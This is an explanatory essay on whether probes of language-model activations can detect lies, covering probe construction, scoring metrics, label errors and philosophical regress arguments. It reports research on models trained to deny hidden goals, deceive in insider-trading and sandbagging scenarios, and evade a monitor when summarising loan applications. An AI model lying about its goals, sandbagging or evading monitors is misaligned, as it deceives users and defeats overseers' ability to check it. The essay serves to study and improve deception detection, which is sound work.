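# Can a model's internal signals serve as ground truth when probes need validated labels?

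## Probes, reasoning traces and the labels they are tested against

Lie detection for language models is a branch of AI safety research that aims to classify a model's statements as lies or as honest. Researchers want to use it to audit models, monitor them in use, and investigate failures. Some detectors use the text a model produces. Others, known as probes, use the numbers the model computes internally while producing that text. To test a detector, researchers need statements already labelled as lies or as honest, and labelling a language model's statements this way is very difficult.

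In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to steer people who ask about graphics processors toward renting them from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and to deny having this goal when asked. A model that was not trained to promote Bird Labs also denies having the goal. Only the first model is lying, but a reader can't tell that from the two conversations alone, so other evidence is needed to label each denial as a lie or the truth.

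A verdict of this sort, attached to an episode, is a *label*. *Ground truth* is a label that researchers accept as correct and score other methods against. For a photograph of a cat, a person can supply it by looking. Whether a denial is a lie is an *internal-state property*, meaning that it depends on what the model believes or aims at, so identical transcripts can differ in it. Other falsehoods can be identified from the transcript alone, as when a tool returns an error and the model reports that the tool succeeded. Hollinsworth and colleagues call these falsehoods "contextual". They call a falsehood "introspective" if, like the Bird Labs denial, it can't be labeled without knowing something about the model itself.

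A *lie* here is a statement that the model makes while believing it is false. A model that gets a recent event wrong because its training data stopped too early is therefore mistaken, not lying. A model can also lie by saying something true that it believes is false. *Deception* is broader and includes statements that are true but misleading. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on *strategic* deception, defined as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity in order to accomplish some outcome. A *model organism*, a term borrowed from biology, is a model that researchers train to have a known trait, such as a hidden goal, so that they can test detection methods on it. The Bird Labs model is an example.

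### Transcript, trace and activations

The transcript is what the user and the model visibly say and do. It is easy to collect and is enough for contextual falsehoods, but it may contain no evidence of a hidden goal. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (The Deception Team at FAR.AI, 2026) illustrates this with a small model organism that uses the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and denies having any such goal unless the user supplies a password. A monitor that interrogates it gets convincing denials. Someone who compared fifty of its physics answers might notice the word, but that would only establish the habit. Whether the denial is a lie depends on whether the model is aware of the habit. The FAR.AI team think it reasonable to say that it is, because the model reveals the goal when given the password.

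Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, often contains information that the answer leaves out. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a model to treat its user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked, the model wrote in its trace that it knew the user was female and should deny this, then told the user that it had no information. Such an admission is strong evidence that the answer was a lie, but training shapes a trace as it does any other text the model writes, so the trace may not faithfully record the computation that produced the answer. Cooney and colleagues raise this worry about their own models, which they had trained on traces containing similar admissions. A trace with no admission is weak evidence of honesty, since a model might conceal something without writing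 about it.

*Activations* are the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text. Researchers hope that a model that lies must somewhere represent that it is lying. The FAR.AI team argue that this is likely when the deception is selective, for instance when a model deceives only if it will not get caught, because such a model has to keep track of the truth it is concealing. They concede that a model could learn to answer "No" to "Are you misaligned?" by reflex, in which case its activations might contain no sign of the lie. Nobody can read activations directly, so some method has to turn them into a verdict, and that method can lose information or pick out the wrong feature.

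### How a linear probe is built

The linear probe is the simplest and most studied of these methods. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of activations for each token at every layer. The researcher picks a layer and a token, say the last token of the model's answer, runs the model on an episode and records the corresponding vector, *h*.

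Having done this for many episodes, the researcher attaches a label *y* to each vector: 1 for a lie, 0 for an honest statement. Then comes the fitting. A logistic regression gives each vector a score

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a single number. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the sigmoid maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting chooses *w* and *b* to make *p* high where *y* is 1 and low where *y* is 0, by minimising the sum of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the training cases.

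The vector *w* defines a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along that direction an activation vector lies. When the probe is fitted in small steps, each training case shifts *w* in proportion to (y − p)h. Labeling a case "lie" therefore moves *w* toward that case's activations, while labeling it "honest" moves *w* away from them.

The researcher then chooses a threshold score above which the probe flags an episode. A common choice is the score at which the probe flags 1% of replies in ordinary chat. This requires no examples of lying, but it assumes that ordinary chat is honest. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on held-out cases, which were not used in the fitting and preferably differ in kind from those that were. More elaborate probes follow the same procedure. The largest one that Hollinsworth and colleagues use is a small neural network that reads six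 layers and many tokens at once, and it needs labels as much as a simpler probe does.

A supervised probe needs labels for both training and testing. Training labels determine the direction *w*, and test labels determine whether the researcher counts a flag as a hit or a false alarm. A wrong training label therefore changes the probe, while a wrong test label changes only its reported accuracy. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) describes linear probes as proposed monitors that score a model's output without requiring ground-truth labels. That description fits a finished probe in use, but not the process of training or testing one.

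### How researchers score a probe

Suppose a test set contains four lies and five honest statements. The probe scores the lies at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the honest statements at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags three of the four lies and one of the five honest statements. The *false-positive rate* is the share of honest statements it flags, here 20%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies it flags (75%) and the share of honest statements it doesn't flag (80%). Here it is 77.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

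*AUROC* does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly drawn lie scores above a randomly drawn honest statement, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, the lie scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. At a threshold of 0.95, this probe would flag nothing and its balanced accuracy would drop to 50%, but its AUROC would still be 0.85.

A detector can therefore have a good AUROC and still miss most lies at any threshold one would want to use. Hollinsworth and colleagues report an example from two of their model organisms. One promotes itself whenever a user compares AI assistants, and the other gives uncritical praise to users who seem to be researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Both deny doing this. The probe detected these denials with an AUROC of 0.90 for the self-promoter and 0.91 for the flatterer. But with the threshold set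 to allow at most 2% false positives, it caught 17% of the self-promoter's lies and 42% of the flatterer's.

One of the nine statements was labelled honest and scored 0.7. If someone re-examines it and decides that it was a lie, the probe's AUROC rises from 0.85 to 0.95 and its balanced accuracy at the 0.5 threshold rises from 77.5% to 90%, even though the probe and its scores have not changed.

### A deception probe and a correction to its result

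Much of the later work on deception probes builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who trained their probe on contrasting instructions. In the version that Cooney and colleagues reimplemented, the model reads an instruction to be honest or to deceive, followed by a factual statement cut off five words before its end. The probe is trained on activations from the last five tokens of this fragment, at a single layer. The label records which instruction the model read. To judge a new reply, the probe averages over all the reply's tokens, excluding any reasoning.

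Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on more lifelike material. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot and receives an inside tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, giving it a chance to lie. Another scenario involves sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test of one's abilities. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 across their test sets. Cooney and colleagues write that the team also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate.

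This second figure depends heavily on how the threshold is set. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce the published performance only by following the released code, which set the threshold differently from the published description. In the description, each harmless reply gets one average score, and the threshold is set so that 1% of those replies exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the harmless replies and took the 99th percentile of their scores, which gave long replies far more weight than short ones. With the threshold set as described, the share of lies caught on a set of roleplaying scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that the threshold was unstable, and that even choosing a different layer could considerably alter the share of lies caught.

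The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs, because they don't depend on a threshold. However, Kumar finds that deception probes with AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks become fragile when conditions shift. Kumar attributes this to narrow training data, because probes trained on a wider range of writing styles reached mean AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on unseen styles.

Recalibrating a threshold and widening the training data are both sensible repairs, but the researchers measured the results against the test cases' existing labels, which may not be right. Smith and colleagues, one of whom, Chughtai, also worked on the Goldowsky-Dill probe, have doubts about the trading scenario in particular. The prompt tells the model to be a trading bot called Alpha and gives it an elaborate persona. The model may take this as real and try to mislead its boss. It may equally take it as an invitation to play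 a deceptive character, in which case its denial is closer to a line in a story than an attempt to fool anyone. If the model is playing a character, a high AUROC on this scenario is no evidence that the probe can detect strategic deception. The model's words are the same in either case, as they were in the two denials about Bird Labs. Readers need to know where the labels came from before they can treat an AUROC as a measure of how well a probe detects lies.

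## Why every source of labels needs checking in turn

Researchers often label lies by applying a rule to a model's behaviour. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) takes the labels for its lie-detection study from Liars' Bench, a dataset of replies by open-weight models. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. This rule is easy to apply, but it assumes that the model's usual answer reflects what it believes and that the model still holds that belief after reading the instruction.

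Smith and colleagues describe a case in which the second assumption probably fails. They used a system prompt (the instructions a model reads before a conversation) to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini claimed to be Qwen, and it rarely dropped the claim unless they showed it convincing evidence or used prompts close to jailbreaks. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They think the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its claim was false but not a lie, and comparing it with Gemini's usual answer would wrongly label it a lie.

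Smith and colleagues rely on how Gemini behaved under questioning, but a model keeping up a lie might behave the same way. They acknowledge that interrogation may be unreliable in this situation, so the method used to check the label also needs to be checked.

### The argument in four premises

The difficulty is general. A *reading* here means any conclusion about a model's internal state, whether it comes from a probe, a person studying a reasoning trace, or a rule like the one above.

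1. A reading settles whether a model has some property only if researchers know that the method behind it is accurate for that property.
2. To know this, they need cases whose status they have established in some other way.
3. For an internal-state property, the other ways are the model's behaviour, its reasoning traces, other readings of its internals, and knowledge of how someone built the case.
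4. Each of these needs the same check before it can settle anything.

A chain of validation therefore either ends at a source that nobody has checked or becomes circular, as when researchers validate a probe against traces and then cite the probe as evidence that the traces are faithful. To avoid both problems, researchers have to rely on something other than a chain, such as several imperfect sources that support one another.

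The first two premises are about methods in general, and the last two are about language models. Cooney and colleagues give some support for the fourth. They sort the evidence that a model holds a belief into behavioural evidence, internal evidence and "instillation" evidence, which is inferred from how someone trained or prompted the model. They do not claim that any one approach is enough. A model's behaviour may be a reflex. Trying to elicit a belief can also change it. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" probably does no harm, but a starter that contains part of the answer might create the belief. Researchers have so far struggled to get evidence that is both reliable and general from a model's internals. A model may not fully adopt a belief that someone tries to instil, especially an implausible one.

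Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by implanting a belief that they can then take as given. They do this by training a model on invented documents from a world in which some claim is true. Smith and colleagues were optimistic about the approach at first, but they now think it doesn't solve the problem. The training doesn't always implant the belief, and researchers have to check whether it did with essentially the same methods they would use to find out what any other model believes.

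### Test sets that contain only detectable lies

Cooney and colleagues reach a version of the regress by considering a contest in which a red team builds models that lie and a blue team tries to catch the lies without raising too many false alarms. For a statement to count as a lie, the red team has to show that the model believes the opposite, which is already a form of lie detection. The red team can therefore enter only lies that some method has detected in at least one setting. Lies that no available method can detect never get into the test set, so the blue team's score doesn't measure how well its detector would do on them.

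The contest can still be useful, because the red team can establish a lie with one kind of evidence and give the blue team another. Cooney and colleagues did roughly this with their own model organisms. They kept replies only if the model's reasoning showed clear signs of the hidden belief, and most of their detectors had to work without that reasoning. They don't know whether a lie that one method can detect also tends to be easier for the others to detect. If it does, even a test set that carefully separates the two kinds of evidence will be easier than the cases people worry about.

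How much the regress matters depends on what one wants from a detector. What Cooney and colleagues call the *weak hope* is that a lie detector can be one useful auditing tool among many, even if it responds to general misbehaviour rather than to lying. To test such a detector, the red team only has to show that its model does the bad thing in question. The *strong hope* is that a detector can support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability at least 95%". The regress is an obstacle to the strong hope, and anyone who wants a probe to serve as ground truth needs something like the strong hope, because a ground-truth verdict has to be good enough to overrule other evidence.

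### Why confidently labelled cases are missing

Smith and colleagues make the more basic complaint that there are hardly any cases of strategic deception that anyone can label with confidence. They borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators simply by its shape. An opossum that plays dead is responding to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. Only the poker player's deception is strategic, and that kind can be hard to tell from the opossum's. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, it probably isn't thinking about the owner's beliefs.

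The same doubt arises about a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been planning to hide its reasons, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities without any awareness of why. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a habit, given how narrow the training was, but they say finding out would take further investigation.

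The doubt about role-play in the trading scenario also applies to other tests. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret agent who guards classified documents and has to tell the President whether there has been a breach. Gemini assured the President that everything was secure, while describing its own rigid posture and steady gaze. MASK would label the reply dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt, but Smith and colleagues think it looks more like fiction writing. When they asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. They interpret this cautiously, since a model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic until asked.

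They still expect strategic deception in AI systems to be identifiable in principle, as it is in intelligent animals, but they object to treating the current examples as ground truth.

### Older versions of the circle

Philosophers call the general difficulty the problem of the criterion. *The Problem of the Criterion* (Chisholm, 1982) takes it from Montaigne. We need a procedure to tell true appearances from false ones, but we can't know that the procedure works unless we already know which appearances are true. Chisholm compares the task to sorting a pile of apples. We can throw out the bad apples because we already know how a bad apple looks and tastes, but we have no such prior test for beliefs.

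Chisholm separates the question of what we know from the question of how to decide whether we know it. The sceptic holds that neither can be answered, because each needs an answer to the other first. What Chisholm calls a "methodist" starts from a criterion and uses it to sort the cases, while a "particularist" starts from clear cases and works out a criterion that fits them. The rule behind the Liars' Bench labels is methodist. Chisholm objects that methodism begins with a sweeping generalisation and gives no reason for choosing that one over another. He is a particularist and follows G. E. Moore, who held up his hand and said that if a theory implied he couldn't know it was a hand, that counted against the theory.

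For a lie detector, the best equivalent of Moore's hand is probably a model that writes in its reasoning that it is about to deceive someone. Smith and colleagues agree that such cases are generally unambiguous. But a particularist needs clear cases of every important kind, and the clear cases here all seem to be lies that models write about. A criterion that fits those lies may not hold for others, and the lies that researchers most want to catch may be of another kind.

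Chisholm admits that we can deal with the problem "only by begging the question". He thinks that the sceptic is no better off, and that particularism is more plausible because we do know many things. This is a good reply about hands and buildings, but a much weaker one about what language models believe, because the dispute is over how much anyone knows about that.

The sociologist Harry Collins found a similar circle in physics. In 1969 Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves with a large aluminium bar, which would vibrate very slightly as a wave passed. Six other detectors found nothing. But *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's summary of Collins's account, reports that Weber criticised all six experiments, and that some of his critics found fault with five of them. Collins's *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018) explains why repeating the experiment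 could not resolve the dispute. Such experiments depend on skills that nobody can fully spell out, so the only reliable way to tell whether one was done properly is to look at its result. But the physicists were running these experiments to find out whether the right result was waves or no waves. Collins named this the *experimenter's regress*.

Some of Weber's critics tried to escape this regress by applying electrostatic pulses to their bars as an artificial signal, and they persuaded Weber to do the same. Their detectors were at least as sensitive as his. In a note on his book *Changing Order*, Collins maintains that this need not have ended the argument, because one can dispute whether such a pulse mimics a gravitational wave. One researcher did object that a pulse at one end of a bar is not equivalent to a wave that acts on the whole of it. Collins's main critic on this point is Allan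 Franklin. According to Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, Franklin regards calibration as a reasonable way to validate results independently of how anyone interprets them. Collins replies that he never called Weber's critics irrational. He claimed that the data did not settle the matter without an agreement about which experiments were competent.

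Lie-detection researchers use instructed lies about simple facts much as physicists used electrostatic pulses to calibrate gravitational-wave detectors. They can produce these lies in any quantity and have fairly good reason to think they know what the model believes. They hope that a detector that works on these lies will also work on lies a model tells for its own reasons. When Cooney and colleagues tried a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type, its median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52, close to guessing, on their trained model organisms. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in accuracy is due to the threshold. The rest could mean that the probe is bad at detecting lies that come from training, or that some of the organisms' false statements were not lies, which Cooney and colleagues accept as a possibility. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations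 from the score alone, just as physicists couldn't tell from a silent detector whether there were no waves or the detector was poor.

Physicists eventually got past their regress. When two interferometers registered a signal in September 2015, Collins, who had followed the field for over forty years, concluded within days that it was real. He writes that physicists can now judge whether an experiment is competent by its outcome. As a sociologist, he does not explain this by saying that the waves were really there. Readers who don't share his method can still take it as a sign that such circles are not always permanent, and thermometry escaped a similar one.

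### How well the premises hold up

One objection to the first two premises is that a method can be accurate before anyone has shown that it is. If a model's activations differ consistently whenever it lies, a probe might track that difference as soon as someone trains it. Chisholm makes a similar point about knowledge, quoting Spinoza's view that we can know something without knowing that we know it. For example, we can see a hand without first testing our eyesight.

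This is correct, so the regress does not show that probes fail. But anyone who uses a reading as ground truth lets it overrule a transcript, or marks down another detector for disagreeing with it, and owes other people a reason for doing so. Smith and colleagues reply similarly to the suggestion that researchers should train detectors on simple deception and hope that they generalise. They accept that this may work, but a developer deciding whether to pause a deployment because of a detector's output needs evidence that it has worked. The first premise is best taken as a claim about what researchers are entitled to treat as settled, and it then seems to survive the objection.

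The list in the third premise leaves out experiments in which researchers alter a model's activations and observe what it then does. These experiments are important, but they combine an internal reading with an observation of behaviour, so the questions about both apply to them. The list also leaves out labels based on common knowledge, such as the assumption that a model believes Paris is in France. Researchers infer these labels from what the model must have encountered in training, so the last item on the list covers them.

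The fourth premise is more vulnerable, because it may make the sources look more alike than they are. The model that denied knowing its user's gender might have produced traces that merely imitated the ones it was trained on, so Cooney and colleagues also gave it new tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where the verb ending depends on who is speaking. Across the male and female versions built on the newest base model, the models acted on the trained gender in 78% of such tasks. This test has weaknesses too. For example, a model could have learned to prefer feminine endings without any belief about the user. But the traces have a different weakness, so having both kinds of evidence is probably better than having only one.

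So the fourth premise shows that no source on the list can settle a label alone, but it leaves open whether several could do so together. That depends on whether they go wrong for different reasons, which a general argument can't establish without examining the particular sources.

### Is there a fact for a probe to find?

All of this assumes that a model either believes what it says or doesn't. That assumption may be too strong on Daniel Dennett's account of belief, which Smith and colleagues adopt. On this account, attributing beliefs to something means taking the *intentional stance* toward it, or predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It has a given belief to the extent that these predictions succeed. Once someone has found the beliefs that best predict what a model does, there may be no further fact about what it "really" believes.

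Smith and colleagues describe a person who arrives at the office and realises they have left their keycard at home. Does the person believe it is on the bed, in the bedroom, or in a coat pocket? Several answers would predict the same behaviour, and there may be no truth about which is right. Smith and colleagues conclude that beliefs can be specified only so precisely, not that they are meaningless. Some labels would exceed that limit. If two accounts of the Bird Labs model predicted the same behaviour in every situation, but its denial was a lie on one account and a mistake on the other, the denial would have no correct label on this view.

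Labels would still need checking on this view, even though behaviour would no longer be mere evidence of belief. The behaviour that matters includes everything the model would do in situations that nobody has tried, and a handful of transcripts is a small sample of that. Smith and colleagues also explain why language models are unusually hard to interpret in this way. A change of context can easily change what a model believes. We can assume that animals want food and safety and work out their beliefs from what they do, but it is unclear what a language model wants, if it wants anything. And in an ordinary conversation, a model's only actions are its statements, so if it asserts something and later asserts the opposite, no other behaviour shows which one it believes. A probe would also be in a weaker position than before, because it could help to predict the wider pattern of behaviour but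 could not overrule it.

The rival view is that believing something means having an internal structure that represents it, which a probe could find. The two views disagree about what it means when a good probe finds nothing. Smith and colleagues mention a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, moving one piece out of the way so that another can attack. The program need not contain a feature that represents discovered attacks, because each one may result from its search for good moves. If a model's deception were like this, the model would lack the relevant belief on the representational view, but on Dennett's view it might still have the belief, and the probe would have missed it.

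Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, take a position between the two. They accept that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations, but they look inside models for practical reasons. Researchers can find out what a person believes by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts. A language model can't collect the money, and the offer might not affect its answers, but researchers can inspect and alter all of its internal computation. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree, that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like.

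The first is *accuracy*. On questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs, the readings should mostly be true, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. But other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, coincide with truth on any set of questions that researchers can mark with confidence. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier examined probes that other researchers had trained for accuracy on statements without negations. When they added negated statements to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

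*Coherence* requires the readings to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a statement is rephrased. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. Researchers can test this without labels. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but a model confident that it does should be equally confident that the number isn't odd. But coherence alone is too weak a test, because properties other than truth are also coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein found that a method built mainly on coherence was fragile.

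*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. This would let researchers read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers they don't know. There is weak evidence against uniformity, since Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction in activation space can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

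The last standard is *use*, which means that the model's output has to depend on the representation. To test this, researchers can shift the activations for a true statement toward falsity and see whether the model gets worse at judging the statement. In more open-ended settings, researchers first need to know something about the model's goals to know what to look for. True beliefs would help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, but the two would behave very differently.

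These standards do not get rid of the regress. Testing for accuracy means assuming which things the model believes, and testing for use means assuming what it is trying to do. But because the standards have different weaknesses, a representation that met all four would have a kind of support that no chain provides. It is hard to say how much. A representation of what most people believe can be mistaken for one of truth when tested for accuracy and coherence, and it might do fairly well on use too, since tracking common opinion would help a model predict what people write. Herrmann and Levinstein also allow that language models may have no representation that meets the standards, in which case they think crediting the models with beliefs would be much less helpful. It would then be unclear what the label "lie" recorded.

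## What a probe learns when its labels are wrong

Any large dataset of lies will contain some wrong labels. The harm they do depends partly on how many there are, but more on whether they follow a pattern. Random errors make a probe look worse than it is, but a probe can learn errors that follow a pattern, which inflates its score.

### Random errors

Suppose a probe gives the right verdict on a share *a* of the test cases, and a share *e* of the test labels are wrong. Suppose also that wrong labels are no more common where the probe errs than anywhere else. The probe then agrees with the label in a(1 − e) of cases because both are right, and in (1 − a)e of cases because both are wrong. (With only two possible verdicts, two wrong ones always match.) This gives

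measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If a probe is right 95% of the time (*a* = 0.95) and 10% of the labels are wrong (*e* = 0.10), its expected measured accuracy is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. Even a perfect probe would score only 0.90. A researcher who knows *e* can recover the true accuracy as *a* = (measured accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*), which here is 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, a more accurate probe has a higher expected score, so researchers can still use the labels to choose between probes.

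AUROC behaves in much the same way. Let α be the share of statements labelled as lies that are really honest, and β the share of statements labelled honest that are really lies. *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) gives the relation

true AUROC = (measured AUROC − (α + β)/2) / (1 − α − β).

If α and β are both 0.10, a true AUROC of 0.95 is measured as 0.86, and no detector can be expected to score above 0.90. The paper applies this formula to labels that their owners have randomly flipped to protect privacy. A central server can then estimate the true AUROC without seeing the true labels.

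Random errors in the training labels also do little harm if there is enough data. Each wrong label moves the probe's weights the wrong way, but correct labels outnumber wrong ones, and the wrongly labelled cases have nothing in common that the probe could learn instead. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues with showing that the classifier with the best AUROC or balanced accuracy on labels corrupted in this way is also the best on clean labels. With a small dataset, random errors make the fit less precise but don't push it in any particular wrong direction.

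### Errors that follow a pattern

Now suppose a dataset contains 1,000 episodes. The model is deceptive in 400, gives ordinary honest answers in 500, and honestly plays a character in 100. The labelling rule counts every false statement as deceptive, including those in the role-plays, so the error rate is again 10%.

A probe that perfectly tracks deception disagrees with the labels on those 100 episodes and scores 90%, while a probe that tracks the labelling rule scores 100%. A researcher who goes by validation accuracy will choose the rule-tracking probe, which flags every honest role-play. Testing on held-out episodes or collecting more episodes doesn't help if the same rule labels them. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) warns that when one mechanism has labelled all the data, high accuracy on a supposedly independent test set may only mean that a method has fitted the systematic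 errors very well.

The first formula fails here because the probe and the labels no longer err independently. If *b* is the share of cases on which both are wrong, then in general

measured accuracy = a − e + 2b.

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a probe with a true accuracy of 0.95 could score anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95. It scores 0.85 if none of its errors fall on mislabeled cases and 0.95 if all of them do. The rule-tracking probe has a true accuracy of 0.90 but scores 1.00. To correct a score, a researcher therefore needs to know both the labels' error rate and *b*, and finding *b* requires correct labels for at least a sample of the cases.

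Label errors in practice tend to follow patterns. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used human checks to confirm that the errors in common benchmark datasets were mainly systematic mislabelling, not just random noise. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from DeceptionBench, a deception benchmark with 150 scenarios. In one scenario, a wealthy client asks the model to present a certificate for a $50,000 donation during a tax audit. The judge that scores the reply is told that the client never made the donation, but the model isn't. A model that believes the certificate is genuine can therefore count as deceptive for presenting it. Gupta and colleagues found that 27 of the 150 scenarios (18%) had at least one version that left out a necessary fact,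 even though the benchmark's reported agreement with human annotators was 97.1%.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, and estimate a far lower label error rate of 0.74%. The falsehoods in FIBS are contextual, so a checker can find the evidence in the transcript. But they estimated the rate by comparing the labels with another model's verdicts, so it misses any mistakes the two share.

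### The direct translator and the human simulator

A probe can learn to imitate the labeller even if the labeller never makes a mistake. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the footage would look fine even though the diamond was gone. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore attach a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be confident of the answer.

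This training could produce a *direct translator*, which translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. It could also produce a *human simulator*, which answers with what a person would believe after watching the footage. If people label every training case correctly, the two give identical answers and fit the data equally well. Their answers differ only when a plan would fool people, which is when a reporter is needed. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and fits the labels better than the direct translator.

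A probe is a very small reporter, and the rule-tracking probe in the 1,000-episode example corresponds to the human simulator. If a researcher deleted the 100 role-plays, every remaining label would be correct, but the deception-tracking and rule-tracking probes would both score 100%, and the researcher would have no way to choose between them. A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person's reasoning from scratch, but it can still match the labeller's verdicts if the model's activations already contain the labeller's likely verdict or some simple feature that the labeller relies on.

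Christiano and colleagues think label errors are a smaller problem than the learning method's *inductive bias*, meaning which solution it tends to settle on when several fit equally well. If that bias favoured the direct translator, training would still find it despite a few mistakes. For example, if 10,000 examples were enough to train it, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable. They also suggest ways to reduce the damage from errors. Researchers could penalise the reporter only for answers that people are confident are wrong, or train another AI to point out how the labeller might be mistaken. Researchers could also look for the few training examples that most affect the reporter's answers in confusing situations, then discard them or relabel them more carefully.

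These remedies assume that someone who looks carefully enough will recognise the right answer. This is plausible for the questions Christiano and colleagues chose, which they stress are about objective facts in the outside world, such as where the diamond is, and not about whether the AI is "lying". But when a model makes a false statement about its own internal state, the labeller may have no way to tell, however carefully they read the transcript.

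Some evidence suggests that probes can learn to track the correct answer rather than the model's output. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes an experiment in which Mallen and Belrose trained models to make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes trained only on prompts without "Bob" could recover the correct answer on prompts with it. In the training prompts, the correct answer and the model's usual output were the same, so the probes could have learned to predict the output, but they seem to have learned something closer to the truth.

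### When truth and the expected answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which probes often did the opposite. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. Someone claiming to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model is supposed to give an ally the true value and a rival the false one. In the main version, each prompt assigns new letters to 0 and 1 and the model replies with a letter, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the same letter for the same bit.

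When the model talks to an ally, the answer that the game prescribes is always the true bit. A probe trained on these trials to predict the truth has the same labels as one trained to predict the prescribed answer, so the two probes are identical. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. With a rival, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so if the probe's AUROC for the truth on rival trials is x, its AUROC for the prescribed answer must be 1 − x.

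Jayabahu trained a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B by rewarding it for playing the game, until it gave a false answer on every rival trial. A probe trained on ally trials then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, which means it ranked almost every pair backwards. The true bit could still be decoded from the same activations, since a probe trained on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000. Someone who believed the first probe was a truth probe might wrongly conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

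The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples as the probe it was compared with, so separating truth from the prescribed answer may not account for the whole improvement. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model believes. In another version, where the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which suggests it wasn't just reading the bit from the prompt. But no model deceived reliably in that version. Training on both kinds of trial also requires labelled examples of deception, which researchers may not have for a model they haven't yet caught deceiving anyone.

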